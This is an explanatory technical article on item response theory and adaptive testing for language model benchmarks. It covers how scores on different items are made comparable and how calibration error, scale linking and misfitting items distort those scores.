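# Comparing and verifying adaptive test scores of AI models

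## How an adaptive test scores a model, and why different items can give comparable scores

An adaptive test picks each question based on the answers so far. The next question is harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one, so few questions are far above or below the test-taker's level. *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) traces the idea to Frederic Lord's work in 1971. Two American admission tests for graduate study, the GRE and the GMAT, later adopted it. AI researchers took it up largely because ordinary testing had become expensive. *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that running one language model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes over 4,000 hours of GPU time or more than $10,000 in fees. An adaptive test can return a score after thirty or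 fifty questions, but different models no longer answer the same questions.

Suppose two language models, A and B, each take a five-question adaptive test and answer three questions correctly. On a conventional benchmark, they would tie at 60 percent. But A's questions were mostly easy and B's were mostly hard, so the tie means very little. Ranking the models, or comparing either with a threshold, requires a score that accounts for which questions each model was asked, and some reason to believe that score.

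### Items, curves and ability

Testers call one scored question or task an item, and they call the full set from which an adaptive test draws the item bank. The ordinary alternative is a fixed form, in which every test-taker gets the same items. Adaptive tests get their scores from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. In the two-parameter model that chance is

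P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the test-taker's ability. The difficulty b is the ability at which a test-taker answers the item correctly half the time. The discrimination a determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability near that point. A test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty answers correctly 73 percent of the time if a = 1 and 95 percent of the time if a = 3.

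The zero and unit of the ability scale are conventions, which analysts usually set using the population of models on which they fitted the curves. In an example from Zhuang and colleagues, an ability of 1.6 is 1.6 standard deviations above that population's average.

In calibration, analysts estimate each item's a and b from the answers of many earlier models, called the calibration models. They then hold these values fixed, so when a new model takes the test, the only unknown is its θ.

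One way to estimate θ is to look for the ability that would have made the observed answers most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and Chang and Ying write the condition for it as

Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − Pᵢ) = 0

where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer to item i and 0 for a wrong one, and Pᵢ is the chance of success at the ability under consideration. If all the items have the same discrimination, the condition becomes very simple: pick the θ at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number.

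Fisher information measures how much each item adds to the precision of this estimate. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), which peaks at a²/4 when ability equals difficulty and the AI model has a 50% chance of success. An item that the AI model will almost surely pass or almost surely fail adds very little information. The standard error, which is the expected size of the random error in the estimate, is one over the square root of the information summed across all items in the test.

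### The five-item case, worked through

Suppose the bank holds one item at every half unit of difficulty, all with a = 1. Model B starts at difficulty 0 and answers correctly. While every answer is right, the likelihood keeps rising with θ and there is no finite estimate, so the algorithm gives the next harder item until B misses one. B answers the items at 0.5 and 1 correctly and misses the one at 1.5. The equation now has a solution, θ = 1.92. The most informative unused item at that ability is the one at difficulty 2. B gets it wrong, the estimate falls to 1.45, and the test ends because its length was set at five items.

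Model A, by contrast, misses the items at 0 and −0.5, then gets the items at −1, −1.5 and −2 right, and ends at −0.55. The total information is about 1.07 for both models, so both have a standard error of about 0.96.

| | Difficulties of the items | Correct | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0 | 3 of 5 | −0.55 | 0.96 |
| Model B | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 3 of 5 | 1.45 | 0.96 |

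A's items have the same spacing as B's but are each two units easier, so A's ability estimate is two units lower. At these estimated abilities, the two-parameter model predicts that if A and B swapped tests, B would get about 4.5 of A's five items right and A would get about 1 of B's.

With only five items, though, the standard error of the difference is about 1.36, so a gap of 2 is about one and a half standard errors. B is probably ahead, but it would take more items to be confident.

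### Two working systems

Two recent systems run this loop on real benchmarks. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025) built Fluid Benchmarking to follow models during pretraining, when a developer may want to test dozens of checkpoints. Li, Tang and colleagues (*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, 2026) built ATLAS for finished models. Both teams took their calibration data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark results.

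| | Fluid Benchmarking | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| IRT model | Two-parameter | Three-parameter |
| Calibration models | 102 | 3,467 to 4,680, depending on the benchmark |
| First item | The same for every model | The one with difficulty closest to ability 0 |
| Next item | The most informative unused item | A random pick from the five most informative |
| Stopping rule | A preset number of items | A standard error of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, within 30 to 500 items |

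Fluid Benchmarking uses a small calibration set partly by choice. Hofmann and colleagues left out fine-tuned and merged models because clusters of near-identical models could skew the fit. Li and colleagues kept a far larger and more varied set of models and filtered the items, dropping any that more than 95 percent of models got right or that barely correlated with the total score.

The three-parameter model adds a floor c to the curve, so that P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). In human testing, people interpret c as the chance of a lucky guess. Li and colleagues warn against interpreting it that way for language models, because the floor may also reflect memorised answers or a tendency to pick certain options.

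Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS both combine the answers with a prior, an assumption about which abilities are common, instead of reporting a plain maximum-likelihood score. Fluid Benchmarking reports the peak of the resulting distribution, and ATLAS reports its mean. On a five-item test, the prior matters a great deal. With a standard normal prior, and taking the peak, A's score would move from −0.55 to −0.28 and B's from 1.45 to 0.76, which roughly halves the gap. With forty informative items the prior has little effect, but anyone comparing two scores should still check that the same scoring rule produced both.

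ATLAS's strictest setting requires a standard error of 0.1, which takes a total information of 100. An item with a discrimination (a) of 1 contributes at most 0.25, so a test made of such items would need at least 400 of them. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday sentence completion, ATLAS needed 41 items on average. Those items must have contributed about 2.4 each, which takes a discrimination above 3. The short tests therefore depend on items with very steep curves, and the standard error is only right if the curves really are that steep.

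The standard error seems to be slightly too low. Li and colleagues compared the short scores with ability estimates from the whole bank. If the standard error were 0.1, the average gap would be about 0.08. On HellaSwag it was 0.157, but it fell to 0.087 when they used the same estimator as ATLAS for the whole bank. With that change, the gap was still near 0.14 on WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles that need common sense) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

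When items differ in discrimination, two models can answer the same items, get the same number right and still receive different scores. Li and colleagues show two models that both scored 83.3 percent on WinoGrande but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The stronger model did better on the harder items, which, they explain, were also the more discriminating ones in this bank. In the two-parameter model, the likelihood equation above weights a correct answer by the item's discrimination a, regardless of the item's difficulty. Adding a floor c, if anything, reduces the weight of a correct answer on an item far above the model's level. Difficulty does affect the score when models answer different items, as A and B did.

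In practice, models get mostly different items. Two models picked at random from the ATLAS experiments had between 11 and 24 percent of their items in common.

### Why the choice of items drops out

The case for comparing such scores has two steps. First, if the IRT model is right, θ describes only the test-taker, and separate parameters describe the items. Then, because calibration placed both items on the same scale, B's failure at difficulty 2 and A's success at difficulty −2 are evidence of where each model falls on that scale.

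The second step deals with the fact that the items were not assigned at random. A got easy items because it had been failing, and it seems that a fair score should correct for this. Adaptive selection may also seem to violate IRT's assumption of local independence, which says that once ability is given, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. In an adaptive test, we can tell that B had done well before just from seeing that it received the item at difficulty 2.

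Mislevy and Chang (1998), in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, resolved this by writing the selection of items into the probability explicitly. Call the ordered list of items a model received, with its graded answers, the test path. The probability of a whole path is a product of two factors:

Pr(path | θ) = [∏ Pr(item k | earlier items and answers)] × [∏ Pr(answer k | θ, item k)]

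The left-hand factor describes the selection rule and does not contain θ, because the rule uses only the record. ATLAS, for example, draws each item after the first at random from five candidates, so for any given path of 40 items the left-hand factor is (1/5)³⁹, whatever the model's ability. Multiplying the right-hand factor by this constant does not change the value of θ at which it peaks. The right-hand factor is the same as it would be for a fixed form made up of the same items, so a tester may score the path as though those items had been chosen in advance.

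This is a missing-data result, in which the items the algorithm never asked count as missing answers. Donald Rubin showed in 1976 when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing, and Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, applied his conditions to tests. In an adaptive test, which answers are missing depends on the recorded answers and on nothing else about the test-taker. The analyst can therefore ignore how the items were selected when computing likelihood or Bayesian estimates of ability, provided the item parameters are known.

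Van Rijn, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models*, point out that the gaps in adaptive test data are "missing at random" in Rubin's sense but not "missing completely at random", and that methods which compare a statistic with its expected scatter need the stronger property. Their smallest example has three items. Everyone starts with the same item, then gets an easy one after a wrong answer or a hard one after a right answer. Only four different records can occur, compared with twelve if two of the three items were given at random. Everyone who saw the hard item got the opening item right, and a naive check would mistake this for a dependence between the two items. Raw percent correct has the same problem, which is why the 60 percent scores of A and B were no use for comparing them.

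The argument also requires item selection to depend only on the record. *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection* (Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn) distinguishes selection based on answers within the test, as in adaptive testing, from selection based on outside information, such as a pupil's school year. The distinction matters most when analysts use test results to recalibrate the items. In simulations with 60,000 test-takers, the item parameter estimates were unbiased when the analysis suited the kind of selection and clearly biased when it did not. A tester who gives a model harder items because it comes from a leading laboratory is using outside information, and should record that.

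Mislevy and Wu treat omitted answers and time limits separately from adaptive selection, because a blank may provide information about ability that the rest of the record does not. The same caution presumably applies when a language model refuses a question or runs out of its token budget.

The standard error needs a separate proof from the estimate because it describes how estimates would scatter over many tests. Chang and Ying supplied that proof. Under the Rasch model, in which every a is 1, and with a bank that has items at every difficulty, the estimate converges on the true ability as an adaptive test grows. After n items, its error is close to normal with a standard error of 2/√n, which is as small as it would be if the tester had known θ beforehand and chosen the best items for it. The result also holds for a limited bank, but the standard error then comes from the information of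 the items actually used.

The paper's proof for the two-parameter model requires discriminations to stay between fixed positive bounds, and its examples show why. If the kth item has discrimination k³, each answer soon moves the estimate so little that an unlucky early run of wrong answers can leave it permanently more than one unit below the true ability. If the discriminations shrink as 1/k, the total information never exceeds about 0.41, so the standard error never drops below about 1.56, however long the test.

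Real banks have finitely many items, so they have bounds. But the theorem is about long tests, and its selection rule matches item difficulty to the current estimate. Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS also favor items with high discrimination, and they may stop after thirty items or fewer. For them, the theorem makes the usual standard error a reasonable approximation but does not guarantee its accuracy.

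### What has to be true

Four conditions carry the argument, and each can fail.

The curves need the right shape. If the chance of success on a four-option question never drops below 25 percent, scoring with a two-parameter curve will count lucky guesses as skill. Li and colleagues checked their fit with RMSEA, a measure of the mismatch between model and data. Psychometricians usually call values under 0.05 good and under 0.08 acceptable, and the five benchmarks had values between 0.044 and 0.069. These values are averages over groups of items, so a group can have an acceptable average and still contain a faulty item.

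Scores from different items are comparable only if the items all measure the same ability. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single ability across six benchmarks, the estimate for Amber-6.7B, an open language model, rose during pretraining even though the model was getting worse at TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. The fit had put its weight on the TruthfulQA items that followed the general upward trend, which hid the decline, so they went back to fitting each benchmark separately. This condition matters more for an adaptive test than for a fixed one, because if the item bank mixes algebra with chemistry, one model may get mostly algebra items and another mostly chemistry.

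Answers to different items must be independent once ability is given. Items that share a passage or a template, or that give away each other's answers, violate this assumption. If B had also received a near-copy of each of its five items, the formula would count ten items and report a standard error of 0.68, although the copies had shown nothing new about B. Mislevy (2011), in *Detecting Local Item Dependence in Polytomous Adaptive Data*, reviews evidence that dependent items end a test too early when the stopping rule uses the standard error, as it does in ATLAS. Dependence also tends to inflate estimated discriminations, so a selection rule that favours high discrimination may well pick dependent items more often than chance would. The direct evidence on ATLAS's banks is fairly reassuring. Li and colleagues measured the correlation that remains between pairs of items after the IRT model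 has accounted for ability. The share of pairs above 0.20, a customary warning level, ranged from 0.2 percent on GSM8K to 2.1 percent on TruthfulQA.

Finally, the item parameters are estimated from a finite set of calibration models, but the formulas treat them as known, and errors in the estimates affect every score. The parameters also define the scale, so an ability of 1.45 from Fluid Benchmarking's item bank is not comparable to 1.45 from ATLAS's, even for the same benchmark, until someone links the two scales.

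### Comparable, repeatable, checkable

If all four conditions hold, A's −0.55 and B's 1.45 are comparable, meaning they can be interpreted in the same way even though they come from different items. Comparability does not imply two further claims that readers might infer from it.

A second run of the test can give a different score. After four answers, A's estimate was −0.75, exactly midway between the nearest unused items, at −2 and 0.5. The algorithm chose the item at −2. If it had chosen the one at 0.5, A would have finished at −0.05 or −0.95, depending on A's answer. ATLAS deliberately adds this kind of randomness to its item selection. Fluid Benchmarking always chooses the same item given the same record of answers, but a language model that samples its answers can still answer differently the second time and then get different items. The scores from both runs would be legitimate, each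 with a standard error of 0.96.

The other is auditability, meaning that an outsider can check how the score was produced. Anyone with A's test path, the item parameters and the scoring rule can redo the calculation in a minute, but nobody can check a score of −0.55 published on its own, even if the statistics behind it are sound. The path alone does not prove that the graded answers came from the named model.

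## Checking how far a score depends on the fitted model

Recalculating a score from the test path checks the arithmetic but does not check the item parameters. Those parameters were estimated in a fit that depended on the choice of calibration models, curve shape and statistical settings. Different choices would have given A and B different scores. Some of that difference would be harmless, because part of what a fit produces is set by convention. The rest is error, which the standard error reported with a score normally leaves out.

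### The scale is a convention

Take any positive number u and any number v. Replace every ability θ with uθ + v, every difficulty b with ub + v, and every discrimination a with a/u. The quantity inside the two-parameter curve becomes

(a/u) × [(uθ + v) − (ub + v)] = a(θ − b)

which is what it was before. Every predicted chance of success stays the same, so no amount of data can tell the two versions apart.

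The usual convention sets the mean of the calibration models' abilities to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* (van der Linden and Barrett, 2015) warns that this can make scores seem to share a scale when they don't. Two teams that follow the convention with different calibration models have scales with different zero points and units.

Suppose a second team calibrates the same items on a stronger set of models, whose abilities average 1 on the first team's scale with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ability θ on the first scale becomes 2θ − 2 on the second. Model B's score falls from 1.45 to 0.9, model A's falls from −0.55 to −3.1, and both standard errors double from 0.96 to 1.92, although neither model has changed. A reader who compared B's 0.9 from the second team with a rival's 1.2 from the first would wrongly rank the rival higher.

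Linking means finding u and v, which requires items or models that both fits share. If three shared items have difficulties 0, 1 and 2 in the first fit and −2, 0 and 2 in the second, the spread has doubled, so u = 2. The average has gone from 1 to 0, so v = 0 − 2 × 1 = −2. In practice, the difficulties are estimates and will not fit a linear relation exactly, so u and v also have errors.

ATLAS uses linking internally. Fitting a whole bank at once would take too much computation, so Li and colleagues split the items into groups of at least 100 and fitted each group separately. They could then put the groups on a common scale because every calibration model had answered every item. No choice of u and v would link ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking exactly, even on shared items, because only ATLAS's curves have a floor.

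The effect of the prior also depends on the convention. A standard normal prior pulls scores towards 0, and on the second team's scale 0 is the level of a much stronger model. Two teams could both use a standard normal prior, link their item parameters perfectly and still score the same short test differently.

### How errors in difficulty reach the score

Linking settles the zero and the unit, but each item's difficulty still has its own error. Let δᵢ be the amount by which the fit overestimates the difficulty of item i. The maximum-likelihood score solves Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − Pᵢ) = 0, and Pᵢ depends on ability and difficulty only through the gap between them. If the errors move the score by Δ, the gap for item i changes by Δ − δᵢ, and Pᵢ changes by about aᵢPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)(Δ − δᵢ). The answers yᵢ are the same as before, so the equation only holds if these changes cancel:

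Σ aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)(Δ − δᵢ) = 0

The factor aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) is the item's Fisher information, Iᵢ. Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ Σ Iᵢδᵢ / Σ Iᵢ

In other words, the score moves by the average difficulty error over the items given to the model, weighted toward the more informative items. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* (Fink, König and Frey, 2025) includes the same expression in a longer formula for bias.

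On a fixed form, this error mostly cancels in comparisons. Two models that answer the same items are affected by the same δ's, and only the weights differ, so their scores shift by almost the same amount. An adaptive test can give the models different items, so less of the error cancels. Suppose the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each model answers 30 equally informative items. The resulting error in each score has a standard deviation of about 0.3/√30 = 0.055. If the models have no items in common, the error in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.077.

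Whether a calibration error of 0.077 matters depends on how precise the test is apart from that error. With 30 items of discrimination 1, the standard error of each score is at least 0.37, so the calibration error would be too small to notice. At ATLAS's strictest setting, each score has a standard error of 0.1. The gap between two scores then has a standard error of 0.14, which the calibration error would raise to 0.16.

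This averaging only reduces errors that are independent from one item to the next. For example, if the calibration set has few strong models, the fit might make every item above difficulty 1 look 0.3 harder than it is. A strong model that answers mostly those items would score about 0.3 too high, while a weak model that is not given them would be unaffected. The gap between their scores would be about 0.3 too large whether the test had thirty items or three thousand. If the same error affected every item in the bank, it would shift all scores equally and leave comparisons within the bank unchanged.

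Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, give some evidence of how large these errors get with language models. They built four item banks, on subjects such as refusing harmful requests and following constrained instructions. They set every discrimination to 1, calibrated each bank on nine models with 40 attempts per item, then left out one model at a time and refitted. Depending on the bank, the median change in an item's difficulty was 0.08 to 0.12, and the 95th percentile was 0.34 to 0.52. The left-out model's estimated ability never changed by more than 0.082. Ability changed less because the item errors average out, but these banks had 183 to 416 items, and the errors would average out less on a thirty-item test.

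Wang and colleagues also simulated how far the difficulties would shift by chance alone if the fitted model were exactly right. The actual shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large. So the relative difficulty of the items seems to depend on which AI models are used for calibration, and more attempts per item would not fix that.

The bigger problem arises when a new model's ability is outside the range of the calibration models, as a new frontier model's often will be. In the bank on refusing harmful requests, the calibration models' abilities ran from −0.76 to 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B, an open model from a family not included in the calibration set, scored 4.91 on the short adaptive test and 3.60 on the whole bank. After Wang and colleagues added 47 new items near its level, its whole-bank score fell to 3.28. They report a standard error of 0.03 for that last score, but they calculated it as if the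 item difficulties were exact, and adding the new items had changed the score by 0.32, about ten times the standard error.

### Why the algorithm picks overestimated items

Errors in an item's estimated discrimination, a, affect the standard error more than the score. In the formula that Fink and colleagues use, each error enters the score multiplied by θ − b, the distance between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. An adaptive test keeps that distance small, so the score changes little. The standard error depends on information, which grows with the square of a. If an item's true discrimination is 1.5 but the estimate is 1.8, the item seems to provide 44 percent more information than it does.

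The algorithm picks the item with the most estimated information. An item can rank first because it is informative or because an error inflated its estimate, so the selected items tend to be less informative than estimated. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance. It makes overestimates more common than underestimates among the items a model receives, so the errors cancel less than they would if both were equally common.

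Wim van der Linden and Cees Glas demonstrated the effect for adaptive tests in 2000 by varying the number of test-takers used to calibrate the items. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012) recount in *Computerized Adaptive Testing* that the algorithm favoured items calibrated on smaller samples at every ability level and almost never used items with below-average discrimination. The pattern was the same with different selection rules and scoring methods, and in tests of 40 items.

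*Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2019) describes a simulated bank of 100 identical items, each with a true discrimination of 1.4. Their estimated parameters differ only because of small calibration errors. When a test assembler picks the ten items that look most informative at ability 0, the estimated information of the resulting test is 20 percent too high. All of this apparent gain is error, since the items are actually identical.

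Olea and colleagues simulated adaptive tests of 20 items, drawn from banks of 197 or 788. With the larger bank and a calibration sample of 500, over 90 percent of the items given to some test-takers of middling ability had overestimated discriminations, compared with about half under random selection. The adaptive tests overstated their information by about 30 percent across a broad range of abilities, and by nearly 40 percent in the worst conditions. At 40 percent, the true standard error is 18 percent larger than the reported one. With a sample of 1,000, the overstatement fell to between 12 and 24 percent. Ability estimates near the middle of the scale were about as accurate as before.

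The scores are less reliable at the extremes. Fink and colleagues cite earlier work in which ignoring calibration error biased extreme scores by 0.3 standard deviations or more. They also point out that ignoring this error makes a precision-based stopping rule, the kind ATLAS uses, end a test too early, because the estimated precision reaches the target before the actual precision does.

It is hard to say how badly this problem affects ATLAS. Calibrating on thousands of models helps, but many of them are closely related, so they probably provide less information than the same number of independent test-takers. ATLAS also picks about 41 items from a HellaSwag bank of 5,600, which is a much more severe selection than in the simulations. Choosing at random among the five most informative items probably helps little, because all five are extreme.

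Testers can reduce the problem by matching items on difficulty alone, but Olea and colleagues found that this made the ability estimates clearly worse. A better option may be to account for the uncertainty in each item's a and b. The tester stores many plausible values from the calibration, instead of one value for each, and averages over them when choosing items and updating the score. Fink and colleagues compared this Bayesian method with two simpler corrections in simulations. All three reduced the errors, and the Bayesian method reduced them most.

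### Testing whether discrimination holds up

A tester can check for overestimated items using existing data. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues did this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) for safety benchmarks that up to 192 language models had answered. They randomly divided the models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first fit and looked up the same items in the second.

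On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept 28 percent of their discrimination, averaged over ten random splits. On HarmBench, another such set, they kept 38 percent. If every item kept exactly 28 percent, a test built from them would have a true standard error about 3.6 times the reported one at the ability level the items match best.

Suppose an item separates the calibration models perfectly, so that every model above some ability gets it right and every model below gets it wrong. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the estimate of its slope, a, grows without limit. With fewer than a hundred models in each half and hundreds of items, some items will come close to this by luck.

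Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then added priors on the item parameters, which make very large discriminations less plausible unless the data strongly support them. Retention rose to 68 percent on AdvBench and 76 percent on HarmBench. Most of the fitted parameters hardly changed, so the priors do not seem to have raised retention just by pulling every item towards the same value. If they had, retention would approach 100 percent and be meaningless. Still, an item that keeps 68 percent of its discrimination keeps only 46 percent of its peak information, so even the improved fit would give standard errors that are too small.

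The final item bank is probably somewhat better than these figures suggest, because each half had only half the models. The figures also come from refusal benchmarks and may not apply to mathematics or coding. But Fluid Benchmarking used 102 calibration models, about as many as one of these halves had, and users of any bank calibrated on about that many models should ask for the same test.

### New families and later models

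Another limitation of random halves is that both contain the same kinds of models. Li and colleagues tried two harder splits on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. In one, they calibrated on 3,296 models and tested 321 models from the Mixtral family, which they had left out of the calibration. In the other, they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The table gives the results under the strictest stopping rule.

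| Test models | Average error in ability | Average error in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.084 | 3.2 points |
| Unseen family | 0.091 | 4.4 points |
| Later models | 0.126 | 4.4 points |

Testing on the unseen family did little to increase the ability error, which was lower than on the random split at the two looser stopping rules. The increase was clearer for later models, whose error was 31 to 50 percent higher than on the random split, depending on the stopping rule.

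The ability column cannot show whether mistakes in the item parameters have distorted the scores, however reassuring its numbers look. The "error" is the gap between a model's score on the short test and its score on the full bank, and both scores use the same item parameters. If every hard item looks 0.3 too hard, as in the earlier case, a strong model's score will be about 0.3 too high on both the short test and the full bank, because the easy items in the bank add almost no information about a strong model. The two scores will still agree, so the "error" will not reveal the mistake.

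The accuracy column is a better check because a model's actual percentage of correct answers on the benchmark doesn't depend on the fitted curves. In that column, the error rose by more than a third for both the unseen family and the later models. The error is still modest, but the cut-off was in May 2024, and the models of late 2026 are much further from that calibration set than the ones in this test.

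### Holding the scale in place with anchor items

Recalibrating on newer models would help with drift, but each full refit moves the scale and makes older scores obsolete. Testing agencies have long dealt with this by using anchor items, which are given to every test-taker or kept unchanged over time. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, applied anchor items to language models in April 2026.

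Their procedure starts with one benchmark and a set of calibration models. They fit the item parameters, group the items by those parameters, and keep one item from each group as an anchor. When they add a benchmark, they fit its items while holding the earlier anchors' parameters fixed, then choose anchors for it too. A new model answers only the anchors. Older models do not need retesting, because nothing their scores depended on has changed.

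They tested this on 395 models with six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and on 428 models with the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predicted accuracy was within 2 to 3 percentage points of the true figure on average, and the error did not build up as the suite grew. On the leaderboard benchmarks, the rank correlation with the full results was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Refitting everything at each step also gave 0.94, but the work required kept growing. Because this test compares predictions with real accuracy, it avoids the circularity in ATLAS's ability errors.

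Some of the success comes simply from asking 100 questions. Randomly chosen questions reached a rank correlation of 0.91 on the leaderboard, and on MMLU they did about as well as the anchors once there were 25 per subject. The method also needs enough calibration models. On the leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 models, and the errors settled only at around 100. When Habba and colleagues chose the anchors by highest discrimination instead of spreading them out, the predictions became much worse, which fits the split-half results for such items.

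The main weakness is that Habba and colleagues only simulated the passage of time. They added existing benchmarks in random order, using answers they already had, so the anchors had no time to change in difficulty. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* states the assumption behind any such design, that the anchors keep their difficulty over time. Public benchmark questions are likely to violate it because they leak into training data. By the formula for Δ, if leaked anchors have become 0.5 easier for new models and supply all the information in the test, every new model scores about 0.5 too high. If they supply a fifth of the information, the excess is about 0.1. Fixing the parameters also preserves any mistake in the first calibration.

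An adaptive test could use the helpful part of this design by giving every model the same small block of spread-out anchor items, replacing any that show signs of drift, and choosing the remaining items adaptively. The anchors would tie later calibrations to the original scale and allow any two models to be compared directly on some shared items.

### What to ask for

Refitting an item bank needs no new answers from the calibration models, so a tester who publishes scores has little reason not to do it. The most useful refits use different subsets of those models, starting with random halves, then a set without relatives of the model under test, then a set without recent releases. The tester has to link each refit to the original scale before comparing scores, or a harmless change in the scale's zero and unit will look like an error. The tester can then rescore the recorded test path with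 each new set of parameters.

The spread of those rescored values estimates the calibration error. The total standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared calibration error and the squared ordinary standard error. Fitting to random halves of the data overstates the calibration error a little, because each fit has less data. Rescoring keeps the original choice of items. To find out whether other parameters would have led to different items and a different score, the tester has to run the whole adaptive test again, or simulate it if the AI model has answered every item in the bank.

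The statistical settings need the same treatment. One is the prior on the item parameters, which made a large difference in the split-half test. Another is the prior on ability, which roughly halved the gap between A and B on a five-item test. A third, easier to miss, is the assumed distribution of ability among the calibration models, which most software takes to be normal. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, refitted 504 sets of human test and questionnaire data with a flexible distribution. In more than half, the fitted flexible and normal distributions differed by at least 10 percentage points of cumulative probability somewhere on the scale. Item parameters, predicted answers and personal scores did not all change together, so Lee recommends reporting the sensitivity of each one separately. There is also no particular reason to expect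 ability to be normally distributed among a leaderboard's models, which include clusters of near-copies.

Another modelling choice is the form of the curve. For language models, letting discrimination vary between items is clearly worthwhile. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discriminations on all eight of their benchmarks. The case for adding a floor to allow for guessing is weaker. A floor improved one of their measures of fit on a single benchmark, and never improved the measure that penalises extra parameters more heavily. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted the answers of 189 models to multiple-choice questions and predicted held-out answers. The one-parameter model, in which every item has the same discrimination, was right 80.9 percent of the time, the two-parameter model 81.6 percent and the three-parameter model, which adds the floor,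 82.3 percent. They also note that data usually determine guessing parameters poorly.

Li and colleagues found that the floor reduced the errors in both ability and predicted accuracy on TruthfulQA. Results were mixed on their other four benchmarks, where the two-parameter model sometimes had a slightly smaller ability error but often needed much longer tests.

Several curves can fit about equally well and still give different scores. For example, if we add a floor of 0.25 to every curve in the five-item tests of A and B and keep a and b fixed, B's maximum-likelihood score falls from 1.45 to 1.11 and A's falls from −0.55 to −0.89. Refitting the model would also change the difficulties, which might make these drops smaller or larger.

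A tester who reported only the correlation between the old and new scores would miss this change, because the correlation stays perfect when both models' scores fall by the same amount. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* gives the same warning for human tests and reports the size of the errors alongside the correlations. For AI models, the tester should list each model's change in score and rank under every refit. In the example, B stays 2 units ahead of A with or without the floor. But if a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 1.25, B would need them under only one of the two curves.

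## Finding items that do not fit and measuring what they do to a score

Refitting the curves on other sets of models cannot fix a faulty item. If the answer key is wrong, models that solve the problem are marked wrong however the curves are fitted. Psychometricians say an item misfits when the answers to it form a pattern that the fitted IRT model does not predict.

### How an item misfits

In the two-parameter model, a stronger test-taker has a better chance than a weaker one of answering any item correctly. A wrong answer key can reverse this. Strong models give the right answer and are marked wrong, while weaker ones sometimes pick the keyed answer by accident or because they make the same mistake as whoever wrote the key. Ambiguous items usually have a milder effect. If two options are defensible, strong models split between them, and the curve of success against ability levels off below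 100 percent. If an answer has leaked, ability is irrelevant for the models that memorised it, while the others follow the ordinary curve.

An item can also depend on a skill or habit other than the ability the tester wants to measure. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found an extreme case in a task of 250 yes-or-no puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Presumably each model gave the same answer to every item. Their accuracies of 49 and 51 percent look like ordinary guessing, but on an adaptive test, either model's score would depend mostly on how many "Yes" items the algorithm picked.

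An uninformative item can still fit well. An item that every model passes can fit with a very low difficulty, and an item with discrimination a = 0.1 may follow its nearly flat curve exactly. Such items waste a question but do little harm to the score. A misfitting item can push the score in the wrong direction, and its fitted parameters may make it look very informative. The algorithm avoids uninformative items because it ranks items by information, but it cannot screen out misfitting ones in the same way because it uses only the fitted parameters.

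### What one bad key costs

Suppose a model has answered nine items, all with a = 1 and b = 0, and got six right. Its maximum-likelihood score is ln(6/3) = 0.69. The tenth item also has b = 0, but its discrimination is 2.5, and the model answers it correctly. If the key is sound, the new score solves

6 − 9P₁ + 2.5(1 − P₂) = 0

where P₁ is the chance of success on one of the ordinary items and P₂ the chance on the steep one. If the key is bad, the grader marks the same answer wrong, and the last term becomes −2.5P₂. The table gives both solutions, and the corresponding scores if the tenth item had been as flat as the others.

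| Discrimination of the tenth item | Score if marked right | Score if marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

The steep item can lower the score far more than it can raise it here. At an ability of 0.69, its curve already gave the model an 85 percent chance of answering correctly, so a right mark from the grader adds only 0.14 to the score, while a wrong mark subtracts more than 0.6. The standard error does not reveal this risk, since it is smaller after a wrong mark (0.51) than after a right one (0.63). This is because the lower ability lies closer to the items' difficulty, where they provide the most information.

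A leaked answer raises the score instead. A model that got three of the nine items right and memorised the answer to the steep item would score −0.07 instead of −0.83.

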